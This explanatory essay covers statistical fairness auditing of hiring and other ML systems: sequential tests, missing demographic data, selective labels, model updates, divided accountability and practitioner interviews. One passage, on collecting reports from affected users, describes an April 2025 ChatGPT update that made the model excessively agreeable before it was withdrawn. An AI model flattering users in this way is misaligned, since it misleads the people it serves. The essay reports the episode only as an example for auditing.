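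If the true rates of advancing are 50% for men and 40% for women, only the man advances in 30% of pairs and only the woman in 20%. After 100 typical pairs, wealth is 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 2.7. After 300 typical pairs it is about 20.5, and the auditor raises the alarm. A stake of 0.2 is the best choice for these rates, but a real auditor doesn't know the rates. The method of Chugg and colleagues therefore adjusts the stake as results come in, and usually needs somewhat more pairs.

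"Auditing Fairness by Betting" compares betting with conventional tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating a conventional test on each new batch without correction led to far more false alarms than the chosen significance level allowed. Correcting for this by halving the level with every batch usually made the test slower than betting to detect unfairness. Betting also kept its guarantee when an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 rounds. It isn't guaranteed to detect a temporary gap between groups, although in practice it will if the gap lasts long enough.

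An auditor can also test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance instead of zero. The time needed depends mainly on the distance between the true gap and the tolerance, and grows with the inverse square of that distance. A true gap of 10 points therefore takes at least four times as long to detect with a tolerance of 5 points as with a tolerance of zero.

Using a different sequential test, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) also found that bias is harder to detect when it is close to the permitted limit. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, they audited how often models predicted that men and women earned more than $50,000, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points and at most 4,000 queries per audit. When the true gap was about 17 points, the audits needed around 200 queries on average and always found the violation. When it was about 9 points, they needed around 2,400,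 and more than a quarter of the runs ended without a conclusion. A company whose gap is slightly above the legal or agreed limit may therefore be the hardest to catch.

### When the group is unknown

All these methods require data on which group each person belongs to. Applicants may decline to say, and organisations may be reluctant to ask or unsure whether privacy law lets them. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) quotes a passage in the European Commission's proposed AI Act that would let providers process special categories of personal data to monitor high-risk systems for bias. Missing answers are also a problem in the audits that New York City requires for hiring tools.

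An auditor can at least calculate how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose *s* of *n* known women advanced, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. The women's selection rate is lowest if all *x* are women and none advanced, and highest if all *x* are women and all advanced:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

If 40 of 100 known women advanced, the reported rate for women is 40%. But if the sex of another 50 people is unknown, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% (40/150), if all 50 are women who did not advance, to 60% (90/150), if all 50 are women who did.

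The chain can do better than this because it knows which of the 50 people advanced. If 20 did, the women's rate is lowest when only the 30 rejected people are counted as women, which gives 40/130 = 31%. It is highest when only the 20 successful people are counted as women, which gives 60/120 = 50%. The same 50 people also affect the men's rate. If 50 of 100 known men advanced and everyone is either a man or a woman, the women's rate could be as low as 0.53 times the men's. At the other extreme, the men's rate could be 0.77 times the women's. The impact ratio of 0.8 from the complete records therefore doesn't establish which group is worse off.

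These bounds hold whatever the reason people left the question blank, but they are wide. Many auditors narrow the range by guessing the missing groups. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from a person's surname and address. Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are 0.4 × 4 to 0.6 × 1, so the estimated probability is 1.6/2.2, or 73%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

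If guesses about which group people belong to are wrong at random, they usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates for two groups are 50% and 40%, and a fifth of the people given each label belong to the other group. The measured rates become 48% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many people.

When an audit guesses applicants' race from where they live, the errors are often not random and may exaggerate a gap between groups. Suppose 45 of 100 Black applicants advance. The method labels 20 of the 100 as white because they live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and 14 of those 20 advance. Of the 80 it labels correctly, 31 advance, so the audit reports a rate of 39% for Black applicants instead of 45%. Auditors should check the guesses against a sample of people who stated their race, to see whether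 the errors are related to who advances.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

To calculate error rates, unlike selection rates, auditors have to wait for outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or an employee did well. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period". For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make, and in medicine it can last months or years.

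When outcomes aren't yet known, the usual substitute is to monitor the input data. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions by introducing artificial changes and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every change that affected the inputs. It missed changes in how the inputs related to fraud when the inputs themselves stayed the same, which no method that uses only inputs could detect. Some tools instead estimate a model's accuracy from its own predicted probabilities, but Solozobov points out that these estimates become unreliable when such a change spoils the model's calibration.

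A model can also become less fair without any change in the applications it receives or its selection rates. Suppose the chain starts offering flexible hours, and women with career breaks now stay in the job much longer than before. Their applications look the same, so the model gives them the same low scores and the selection rates don't change. But the tool now rejects more women who would have stayed.

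The chain will not discover this mistake by waiting, because it sees how well applicants do only if it hires them. Statisticians call outcomes that appear only after a favourable decision "selective labels". Suppose 100 women apply, the chain hires 40 of them, and 30 do well. If 10 of the 60 rejected women would also have done well, the tool found 30 of 40 good candidates, or 75%. If 30 would have, it found only half. The chain's records would be identical in both cases. Without further assumptions, the share of good candidates the tool found could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

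*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness when outcomes are missing for the people a system rejects. It proposes predicting those outcomes and allowing for the uncertainty of the predictions. In partly simulated tests, this method was about as fair and accurate as a system that could see every true outcome, but an employer using it would depend on a second model that it also could not fully check. A more direct solution is to accept a small random sample of people below the threshold and see how they do. A lender might be able to afford this for small loans, but a hospital or court may have good reasons to refuse.

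Even when every outcome is known, auditors have fewer people to compare, because checking whether a tool finds good candidates equally often in both groups uses only the good candidates. If a quarter of applicants are good candidates, an audit that requires 385 good candidates per group needs about 1,540 applicants per group. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found error-rate audits considerably harder than selection-rate audits. On one dataset, with true gaps of about 8 points and the same 5-point tolerance, 70% to 80% of the runs were inconclusive.

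Ghosh and colleagues built an early monitor that compares scores, so it doesn't need outcomes. It ranks the members of each group by score and compares the groups' average scores at each level of the ranking. This can reveal a gap that the current threshold hides. In their invented example, two groups have the same selection rate at one threshold, but a small change to the threshold gives them rates of 60% and 90%. The method cannot show whether the higher scores are deserved.

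### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Software for running these checks has become easier to use. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a free tool that lets a user write a fairness condition in one line, such as a maximum difference between two groups' selection rates. The tool recalculates the rates as decisions arrive and warns the user when the difference is too large. They tried it on the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025, using a public database that EU law requires large platforms to report to. The automated share of decisions stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English content. For German content, it often fell below 80% on weekdays and approached 100% at weekends, which might mean that the store had too few German-speaking moderators.

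An outsider could find this pattern within days without asking Google for anything. But a simple trigger compares the observed difference with a limit, so, like a monthly z-test, it is more likely to raise a false alarm the more often it is checked. FairMon can smooth its estimates when data is scarce, which helps but does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

It is also difficult to tell whether an update made a model fairer. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied audits that run the original and updated models on the same people and compare the gaps between groups. Simply subtracting one gap from the other gives a biased estimate of the change. Even if two groups have equal rates, their rates in a sample will differ a little, and an auditor who ignores the direction of the gap will always count that difference as positive. In one example, the original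 model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the audit would on average report an increase of only about 3 points. Averaging the results from ten such periods makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the bias.

Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits and analysed each with two standard methods of calculating a confidence interval, which gave intervals of the same width. Switching from one method to the other raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 were findings that the update had reduced the gap when it hadn't. A vendor that could choose the method after seeing the results could pick whichever one showed progress.

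Even a real reduction in the gap between groups can come with worse predictions for one of them, as it did for men in the surgical study. In Ceross and Zhu's example using US census records, regular updates narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. The false positive rate for Black people rose under both weightings. Ceross and Zhu therefore recommend reporting each group's rate as well as the gap.

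*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* is about whether an auditor could approve future updates in advance. The owner tells the auditor what family of models it may switch to, and the auditor looks for members of that family with the same gap in selection rates between two groups as the current model. The auditor needs more examples if the family can treat the two groups differently in more ways, and about four times as many to halve the permitted error. This is never harder than learning how the model decides, and may be easier. But if the family can fit any pattern in any amount of data, no finite number of examples is enough. An owner who reserves the right to switch to any model therefore cannot get lasting approval, and the auditor has to test again after each change.

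### What a monitor cannot decide

A statistical monitor only checks the groups and measures that somebody thought to include. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose also collecting reports from the people affected and looking for patterns as the reports accumulate. Their main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand and withdrew the update about a week later, after many users complained online. People who report problems are not a random sample, so their reports can't replace selection rates, but the reports may help an auditor choose which rates to calculate.

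Somebody also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and common conventions can give different answers. After the supermarket chain raised its threshold, the impact ratio was 0.6, far below the four-fifths convention, but the gap between 20% and 12% was only 8 points, within the 10-point convention that Narla used. Ceross and Zhu advise setting the acceptable gap before looking at the results, considering the consequences of errors for each group and the views of the people affected. More data would make the 8-point estimate more precise but would not show whether 8 points is too much.

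The organisation must also decide how to respond to an alarm. Solozobov offers a score for whether the evidence is good enough to support a decision, but leaves each organisation to decide which scores should lead it to continue, escalate or intervene. Dai and colleagues point out that the possible responses depend on who runs the reporting system. A developer can go back to an earlier version, whereas a hospital using someone else's product can send feedback to the company and warn its own staff.

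## Why divided responsibility may leave no one checking: theory and experiments

A hospital can respond to bias in another company's product only if someone has looked for it. When several people or firms share a system, each may expect another to check, and some may prefer not to know. A company can solve the first problem by naming the person responsible, but that won't help much if that person is better off finding nothing.

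### Too many contributors

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers: the problem of many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and a software industry that owned its products while disclaiming liability for them.

Nissenbaum borrowed the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of blame, under which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault. When many people contribute to a harm, one person can cause it while another is at fault. In the supermarket example, the product manager who chose supervisors' ratings as the target may have caused the gap between women and men, but the choice may have looked reasonable. An engineer who forgot to compare the two groups was at fault but did not create the gap.

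Machine learning adds more contributors. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that developers often start from a model that a large technology company has already trained for general use. Many people built that model without knowing what others would do with it.

Developers can also use statistical error as a new version of the "bug" excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can dismiss any mistake as one of the expected 6%. The 94% figure could hide a large gap in error rates between groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to one group and 100 to another, and half of the 60 mistakes fall on the smaller group. Its error rate is then 30%, against about 3% for the larger group, though the detector is still 94% accurate overall.

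Nissenbaum's argument is mainly about who answers for harm afterwards. It takes another step to explain why nobody checks beforehand, and a standard model from game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, supplies one. Suppose that *n* people could each run a check at a personal cost of *c*, and that all of them gain *b* if at least one does. A person acting alone will check whenever *b* is larger than *c*. With several people, each hopes that another will pay the cost. If they cannot coordinate, they settle into a pattern where each checks only some of the time, and the cost of checking equals *b* times the chance that none of the others does. It follows that

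chance that nobody checks = (*c* / *b*)^(*n* / (*n* − 1)).

Adding people who could notice a problem makes it more likely that nobody checks. If the burden of checking is half the benefit, a person alone always checks, but two people both fail to check 25% of the time, and five people all fail to do so 42% of the time.

The model assumes that people cannot agree on who will do the work, but organisations exist to arrange this. It therefore predicts that appointing one person should help a great deal. Cooper and colleagues make the related point that a court or regulator can hold someone such as a company officer answerable because of their position or resources, even if they did not directly cause the harm. This reduces the need to trace the fault through every contributor.

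*No One to Blame* (2026) argues that accountability for AI cannot be achieved under any of nine conditions, including when several teams in an organisation share responsibility. This seems too strong for bias in hiring, because the 1978 US guidelines made the employer responsible for keeping figures on its selection procedures, however many people had helped to build them. Cooper and colleagues also regard tracing harm through reused models as a solvable technical challenge.

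### Responsibility lost between firms

When responsibility is divided between firms, there may be no shared manager who can appoint someone to check. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged possible harms but usually thought that someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with them.

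Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, which means dividing software into parts that engineers can build without knowing how the others work. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but engineers who work this way also learn to treat whatever lies outside their own part as someone else's concern. One participant compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipes, which someone else then turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation did not think correcting biased output was his job. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed final responsibility with the client who deployed the service.

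The client may know less than he assumed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a deployer may be unaware of a risk:

- a supplier knows about it but keeps it confidential;
- the supplier has not noticed it;
- the risk comes from combining several suppliers' products, so it appears only in use.

A bias audit of each product could miss the last kind. Suppose the supermarket chain buys a tool that scores applications and a second tool, from another vendor, that scores video interviews. Each advances 60% of the men it assesses and 51% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.85 for each tool, so each vendor can truthfully report that its tool passes the four-fifths rule. But 36% of men and 26% of women get through both stages, which is a ratio of 0.72. Neither vendor has the data to calculate this combined ratio, and the chain may see no need to because both products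 have been audited.

Widder and Nafus also help explain why checks before release are more common than checks after it. They found that engineers attended to some ethical problems, especially those that had attracted public concern and that a team could package as a separate task, such as narrow forms of bias and privacy. A team can package a comparison of a model's results for women and men on a test file in this way, but not the work of tracking how a customer uses the model. One participant had worked closely with a customer on a prototype but could not find out what the customer later did with it, because follow-up did not "scale". Another said he had no working time allocated to responsible AI.

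The division of labour did not stop everyone from checking. One engineer inspected a client's videos for a project described as object tracking, and saw garment workers who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. She realised that the system would record their breaks as inactivity. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. She may have been the only person on the team who watched the videos, so the harm might have gone unnoticed if someone else had handled the data.

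These interviews are good evidence of how engineers understood their jobs, but they cannot show how often a missed handover leads to a biased result. The researchers found some participants through existing contacts and referrals, and 26 of the 27 were men. Their account implies that bias should be more common where products from different firms connect than inside any one product, which others could test.

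Long supply chains also make it harder to repair the damage. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let each participant plausibly blame another part of the chain. A supplier's mistake can still hurt a company through its reputation or contracts. A paper discussed on Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, adds that supply chains are consolidating around a few providers, some of which may become "too big to fail". A customer could then know which provider caused a problem and still have no way to make that provider fix it.

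*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes keeping the deployer primarily responsible while giving suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Under this rule, the chain would have to measure the combined impact ratio, and each vendor would have to give the chain what it needed to do so. This looks more workable than asking every engineer to foresee every use.

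### Blame for the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people sometimes blame the wrong person, someone who had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who responded wrongly when the plane stalled. The official investigation cited the crew's responses, their training and how the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could disable these sensors and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

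In hiring, the person closest to the decision is the recruiter who could have overruled the algorithm's score. If a rejected applicant complains, the vendor can say that its model only made a recommendation, and the employer can retrain or dismiss the recruiter. Both might then leave the model unchanged. The theory predicts that recruiters with a formal right to overrule an algorithm will be blamed even if they lack the time or information to do so.

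Elish's own counterexample suggests that blame may settle on operators less often with bias than with crashes. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Nissenbaum had used the case to illustrate the problem of many hands. Yet blame did not settle on the technicians who operated the machine, and numerous lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction except from patients who felt pain. Inquiries had also already assigned fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

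Bias usually comes to light slowly, and a recruiter who reads one application at a time cannot see a difference in selection rates between groups. A recruiter seems most likely to become the "crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure they had little control over, when one rejected applicant's story gets into the news before anyone has compared those rates. Elish studied a few prominent accidents, which cannot show how often this happens. She also says the concept is not meant to explain why gaps in accountability arise. It is more useful for understanding why an investigation might stop too soon.

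### What a firm gains by not looking

These accounts do not require anyone to act in bad faith. The incentive argument is that a firm may decide not to check because a check costs it money now, the people who would benefit most are outsiders, and a written finding could later help them in court.

Invented figures can show when this makes sense. Suppose the supermarket chain can check its tool for $20,000. There is a 30% chance that the tool has an unlawful gap, which would cost $100,000 to repair. If the chain never checks, there is a 5% chance that a claimant discovers such a gap and wins $2 million. If it checks, finds the gap and does nothing, that chance rises to 15%, because the claimant can use the report. Repairing the gap removes the risk.

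| Choice | Expected cost to the chain |
|---|---|
| Do not check | 0.3 × 0.05 × $2 million = $30,000 |
| Check, and repair any gap | $20,000 + 0.3 × $100,000 = $50,000 |
| Check, but leave any gap | $20,000 + 0.3 × 0.15 × $2 million = $110,000 |

The chain does best by not checking. If an unrepaired gap would cost rejected applicants $500,000 in lost wages, their expected loss is $150,000, but the chain leaves this out of its calculation. The check is well worth making when everyone's costs are counted.

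In this example, the chain would avoid checking even if the report could never reach a court, because checking and repairing costs $20,000 more than doing nothing. The risk that the report will be used as evidence matters most to a firm that expects to leave a gap in place, as a chain might if it cannot retrain its vendor's model and does not want to stop using it.

Doubling the chance of discovery to 10% raises the expected cost of not checking to $60,000, so the chain would prefer to check and repair. But if it shares the liability equally with the vendor, each expects to lose only $30,000 by doing nothing. Neither will then spend $50,000 alone, even though doing so would save the two firms $10,000 in total. Dividing responsibility can therefore remove an incentive that was strong enough for one firm. A contract that splits the cost of the check would restore the incentive, but someone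 has to think of writing it.

The law also affects whether ignorance protects a firm. Under the three-step test for disparate impact, liability depends on what an employment practice does and whether the employer can justify it, so an employer cannot defend itself by saying that it never measured the effect. Ignorance helps mainly in practice, because a claimant has to prove the disparity and may lack the data.

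The 1978 guidelines reduced this advantage by making it risky for employers not to keep records. If an employer had not kept the required figures and employed fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, federal agencies could infer adverse impact from the missing data. The EEOC's vote to rescind the guidelines weakens this pressure to measure.

An employer's knowledge of a gap would matter more under the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower view of disparate impact, which looks for signs of intent. Knowledge isn't intent, but an employer that kept using a tool after reading a bad report would probably look worse than one that had no report. The final step of the current test, which concerns less discriminatory alternatives, can also make knowledge a disadvantage, because the easiest alternative for a claimant to point to may be one that the employer's own engineers found.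 This step may therefore discourage some firms from looking for fairer models, although it was meant to encourage them to do so.

Firms respond to commercial pressure as well as legal risk. One of Widder and Nafus's participants worried that raising ethics with every customer would create a bottleneck and lose sales. Others thought responsible AI would win customers, and one said his company had cancelled a contract after a customer's unethical use of its software was widely reported. Concern for its reputation can give a firm a reason to check for problems, but mostly when outsiders are likely to discover them anyway.

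### An experiment with 400 AI engineers

If biased tools came mainly from prejudiced programmers, a company could look for the responsible person in its engineering team. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this idea by asking about 400 engineers to build the same kind of algorithm under different conditions. Most were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, and 60 were freelancers hired online.

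Each engineer had to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical details that appear on a job application. The data came from an international survey of adult skills run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It included everyone's score on a standardised test, so the researchers could check each prediction against it. This avoids the selective labels problem that employers face. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions.

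The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

1. The control group received biased training data, from a sample that left people out in a realistic way.
2. The second group received data without this problem.
3. The third group received the biased data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The fourth group received the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

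Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), who registered the design in a public database, described the biased sample as skewed against women and in line with stereotypes about who is good at maths. They also planned to vary the rewards by setting either a high or a low accuracy threshold for passing the assignment and offering students one of two levels of extra credit for the same improvement. All the engineers would be judged on a representative population, even those who trained their algorithms on an unrepresentative one.

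Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with better data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives. This complicates the choice between "biased programmers" and "biased data" as explanations, since whoever supplies the data also affects how hard the engineers try. They presumably try harder with good data because an extra hour of work achieves more.

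The engineers' own characteristics mattered less than is popularly thought. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased algorithms. The comparison is weak for some groups. Only about 5% of the engineers, around 20 people spread over four conditions, were Black or Latino.

Diversity helped in another way. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be similar, so averaging their predictions cancelled out fewer mistakes than averaging across genders. If two equally accurate predictions have errors of variance *σ*² and correlation *ρ*, their average has an error variance of

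*σ*² × (1 + *ρ*) / 2.

If the correlation were 0.8, to use an invented figure, averaging would remove only 10% of the variance, compared with 30% if it were 0.4. A mixed team can therefore make better predictions even if its members are all equally biased.

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing the scatter of their errors rather than the systematic bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Random assignment does not settle why the engineers who understood the paper did better, since they may have been stronger engineers anyway. The result is still discouraging for a company that distributes guidance on fairness and assumes its staff will apply it.

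The experiment is strong evidence that data can matter more than who the programmer is, at least for this task, but much weaker evidence about organisations. Each engineer worked alone on a whole algorithm, for a grade or a payment, and the researchers knew the right answers and were certain to check the work. No manager chose the target or set a launch date, and no customer changed the threshold. Even the bias in the data came from someone's decision, because the researchers chose who was missing from the sample. In a company, an executive might make that decision by refusing to pay for better data.

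*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) describes experiments in which participants acted as managers deciding whether to adopt AI for hiring at a technology company and for lending. The experiments varied what participants read about algorithmic bias, but not who would answer for the results. An experiment on divided responsibility would need to give the same biased system to either one person or several, and record whether anyone measured the bias.

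### Answering for the method or the result

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people judge better when they know they will have to justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability weakens a bias, leaves it unchanged or strengthens it.

Holding people accountable can improve their judgment or make it worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, lists experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their views and gave probabilities that better matched reality. In other experiments, they became defensive, paid attention to uninformative details or put more effort into a failing plan because they had already invested in it. A manager who has just bought a hiring tool might react like the people in this second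 group of experiments if an auditor asks whether the purchase was wise.

It also matters who people answer to, because accountability can change what they say without changing what they think, particularly if they already know what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* tested professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate. Advertising is very different from bias auditing, but the result is a reason not to have a fairness analyst report only to the manager whose launch the findings could delay.

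An organisation can hold people to account for following a good procedure or for getting a good result. Psychologists call these process and outcome accountability. The internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed relies mostly on process accountability. Measuring the gap between groups after release makes outcome accountability possible.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine laboratory experiments and found no significant overall difference in performance between people held accountable for their results and people held accountable for how they worked. Those accountable for results did better on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and those accountable for process did better on simple ones, by 0.96. If this applies to audits, a company might judge staff on whether they followed the instructions for a routine monthly calculation,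 but on results for the harder work of keeping a changing system fair.

These experiments give limited support for that conclusion. Their results varied greatly even within the simple and complex groups of tasks, and only three of the nine tasks counted as simple. One of those three was inventing ideas for a new product, which many people would call complex. The table of participants also gives identical group sizes for two experiments, and its rows add up to 1,362 people, although the paper reports 1,080. One of the original papers, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), supports a more modest conclusion. In three studies, process accountability improved judgment on simple tasks, but this advantage did not extend to complex ones.

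Holding people accountable for either process or outcomes can go wrong. Tetlock and Mellers warn that a process can become a ritual meant to deflect awkward questions. A vendor could complete every document in an internal audit and never learn that its customers reject women more often than men. Judging people by outcomes can tempt them to manipulate the figures. When the food company Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, some changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. A human-resources manager whose bonus depended on the impact ratio could raise it by encouraging more men with weak applications to apply, which would lower the men's selection rate without helping any women.

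Outcome accountability can also be unfair to the manager who answers for the results. Selection rates may change because a local factory closed and a different group of people applied. Punishing the manager for such a change would give the next manager a reason to avoid measuring anything.

More pressure does not necessarily make an auditor better at telling biased systems from fair ones. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three imaginary forecasters who are equally skilled but differ in how much evidence they need before raising an alarm. In the z-test on 100 men and 100 women, an auditor who expects blame for any missed bias might likewise lower the cut-off from 1.96 to 1. This raises the chance of detecting a true 10-point gap from 29% to about 67%, but also the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 32%. To reduce both kinds of error, the auditor needs more applicants or better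 data, and usually has to ask someone else to pay for them.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest that organisations can mix the two kinds of accountability. Some financial firms limit the risks traders may take and reward them for profits within those limits, but may dismiss a trader who makes money by breaking the rules. A supermarket chain could require its human-resources manager to measure the gap every month with a fixed method, and judge the manager partly on how quickly a confirmed gap was investigated and reduced. The manager would then not be penalised for finding a bad ratio or credited for a good one that nobody had measured properly.

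## What engineers, managers and auditors say in interviews

Measuring a gap every month takes staff time and a manager who wants to know the result. People who build machine-learning products have often told interviewers that they had neither.

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of how commercial teams deal with unfairness in their products. The researchers interviewed 35 people on 25 teams at 10 large companies. More than half worked on language or image systems, such as translation and photo captioning, and the rest on products such as search engines, chatbots and tutoring software. In the main round of 29 interviews, the researchers asked people to recall times when they had discovered that a product was unfair and to say what they would have asked an all-knowing oracle at that moment. They then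 asked how the team now tried to answer that question. They also surveyed 267 practitioners to test how common the interviewees' experiences were.

### Learning about bias from complaints

Teams often learned of serious problems from customer complaints or press reports. One engineer who worked on image classification said that a team had to release its model, and then "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". By contrast, teams went looking for security weaknesses. In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after release, despite running user studies.

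Small user studies may be part of the reason. A researcher on a chatbot team said the team recruited eight or ten people at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of ten will include nobody from that group about 60% of the time. When the sample does include one or two members, they might run into a problem, but the team could not tell from so few people how common it was.

Of the respondents asked, 49% said their team had already found possible fairness problems in its products. Of the rest, 80% suspected that some had gone undetected, so about 90% either knew of a possible problem or suspected one. Suspicion isn't evidence of bias, but a team that has never reported a problem may have one it hasn't found.

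Waiting for complaints works better for some products than for others. A user can see that a captioning system has labelled a female doctor as a nurse. One team found this mistake in its own product with a carefully designed test set. A rejected job applicant cannot compare their result with everyone else's, so a complaint that identifies a gap in the supermarket chain's selection rates could take a long time to arrive.

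A complaint also describes a single case, which colleagues may dismiss as a one-off. The manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that a hundred more examples of the same failure would make it much easier to get enough people in the company to accept and solve the problem. Of the survey respondents asked about tools for finding further examples, 62% said such tools would be at least "very" useful. A regular comparison of groups would supply this kind of evidence if it started before the complaint arrived.

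Once a team agreed there was a problem, it could change what users saw instead of retraining the model. The captioning team traced its mistake to imbalances in the training data, and fixed it by replacing both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". Several teams preferred small patches to fixing the root cause, because a larger change could improve the fairness figures but make the product worse for people who relied on its old behaviour. But some patches, such as blocking particular outputs or requests, harmed other groups of users.

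### Not knowing whom to compare

Many teams could not compare groups because they did not know who belonged to which group. For example, privacy law or district policy often prevents companies that make software for American schools from collecting pupils' race or sex. These companies may know the demographic make-up of a whole school, but one interviewee pointed out that only the gifted pupils, or only those receiving remedial help, might be using the product.

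A data scientist who worked on automated hiring described a team that built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it because it was "buggy". The worry was reasonable, since wrong guesses can make a real gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. But without the tool, the team had no way to check its product for bias.

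Other teams were unsure which groups mattered. A technical director said that people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that for software that marks essays, the important difference might be whether the writer is a native speaker. This kind of knowledge is hard to find inside one team. Customers told the captioning team that its system recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified those from others. A developer said that adding photographs was harder than it sounded because nobody on the team knew what all of the missing celebrities looked like.

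Repairs often depended on the people who collected the data. An engineer working on essay marking needed high-scoring essays by African American students, but the files from the data-collection team contained few. Finding more meant deciding which schools to approach and paying people to mark extra essays. Most interviewees said their teams had no process for collecting balanced data. One engineer wanted better communication between those who gathered the data and those who built the models. About half of the survey respondents who were asked about tools for this rated them "very" or "extremely" useful.

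Few teams had a fairness measure that they could track. The researchers asked roughly 70 survey respondents, about a quarter of the total, whether their teams had such measures or ran automatic fairness tests. Only 23% (about 16 people) said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams had fairness measures, and 20% (about 14 people) said the same about automatic tests. With so few respondents, these percentages are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

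### What engineers did with fairness software

Free toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn can calculate group comparisons, but their users still have to decide what to compare. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners make these decisions. All had run into fairness problems at work, but none had used a toolkit.

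Each participant first built a model to predict which pupils needed extra tutoring, using records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. In an hour-long session, they then explored both toolkits and tried to use one to check and improve their model, thinking aloud as they worked.

Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fairer by removing or ignoring such attributes, and none of the seven considered whether other entries might carry the same information. Eleven people are too few to show how common this mistake is. Even if they had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with about 31% to 89% of practitioners making it.

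The toolkits also influenced what participants chose to predict. Seven began by predicting a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category when they saw that the toolkits offered more help with that. This switch can hide unfairness. If a model underestimates every girl's grade by one point, a comparison of who falls below the cut-off for tutoring will show the error only for girls whose grades are close to the cut-off.

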